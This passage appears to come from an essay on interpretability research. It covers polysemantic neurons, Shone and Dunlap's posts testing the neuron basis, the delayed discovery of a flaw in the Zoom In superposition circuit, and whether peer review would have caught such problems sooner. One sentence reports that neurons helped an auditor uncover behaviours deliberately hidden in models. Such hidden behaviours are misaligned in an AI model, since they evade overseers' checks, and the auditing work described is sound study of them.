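One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looked only at what activates the neuron would see computer security and the Bible, and might well call it polysemantic, even though its effect on the model is simple. An automated description of its inputs doesn't mention "John". Much of the disagreement over definitions arises because some researchers judge a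 neuron by its inputs and others by its effects.

Shone and Dunlap read those effects with the J-lens, which the interpretability team had published in July as part of its latest change of method. The tool helped them reopen a question that the team had treated as largely closed since 2023.

The second post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether any of this is useful. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training anything or using labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than trained classifiers, so the simplest trained tools did well here too. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models.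 Two and a half years earlier, Casper had wanted to see similar comparisons between SAEs and other methods on practical tasks.

Both posts appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, not transformer-circuits.pub. They show that people at the company were willing to test the assumption behind much of the team's work, but the posts aren't a retraction by the people who wrote the original papers.

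### Whether referees would have been quicker

| Problem | Who found it | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers missing from the note on very active features | Nanda | 3 days | A dated edit with a new comparison |
| No test of SAEs against other methods in the Claude 3 Sonnet study | Casper | Same day | A comparison on one task, 5 months later |
| Neurons measured in an unfavourable way in circuit tracing | Arora and colleagues | Under 2 years | A refereed paper, then more work on neurons |
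| The superposition circuit in *Zoom In* | Cammarata, a co-author | 6 years 7 months | A dispute that is still going on |

Neither self-publishing nor peer review is to blame for the last delay. *Zoom In* appeared in a journal, Distill, which had referees. But the essay opened the experimental Circuits series, in which contributors had much of the say over what to publish, and Olah was one of the journal's editors, so it did not go through a demanding version of the usual review process.

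A stricter referee could have asked for a second example of the circuit, or for evidence that any later neuron read the car back out. These are ordinary requests, and if the researchers had looked and found nothing, they would have had to present superposition more tentatively. Neither request required noticing the V shape, which a referee probably would have missed. Cammarata had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours without seeing it, and then, Head Topics reports, saw it in about five seconds.

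Anyone could download InceptionV1 and look at the same neurons, so lack of access can't explain why the misreading survived for more than six years. By the time the theory had become important to SAEs, most researchers had moved on to language models, and few would have expected much credit for rechecking an old finding about images of cars and dogs.

After Cammarata raised the problem, self-publishing let the argument move quickly. A clarification, a technical paper and two related studies from another company appeared within 39 days, a period in which a conference would barely have had time to collect referees' reports. Some caution is still warranted because Goodfire, a business that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, gains if people believe that networks are easy to read.

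The essay had some informal review. Cammarata writes that he took the overall score out of a draft but put it back because early readers felt lost without even a rough number. The 90% figure became one of the most widely repeated parts of the essay and one of the parts other researchers trusted least.
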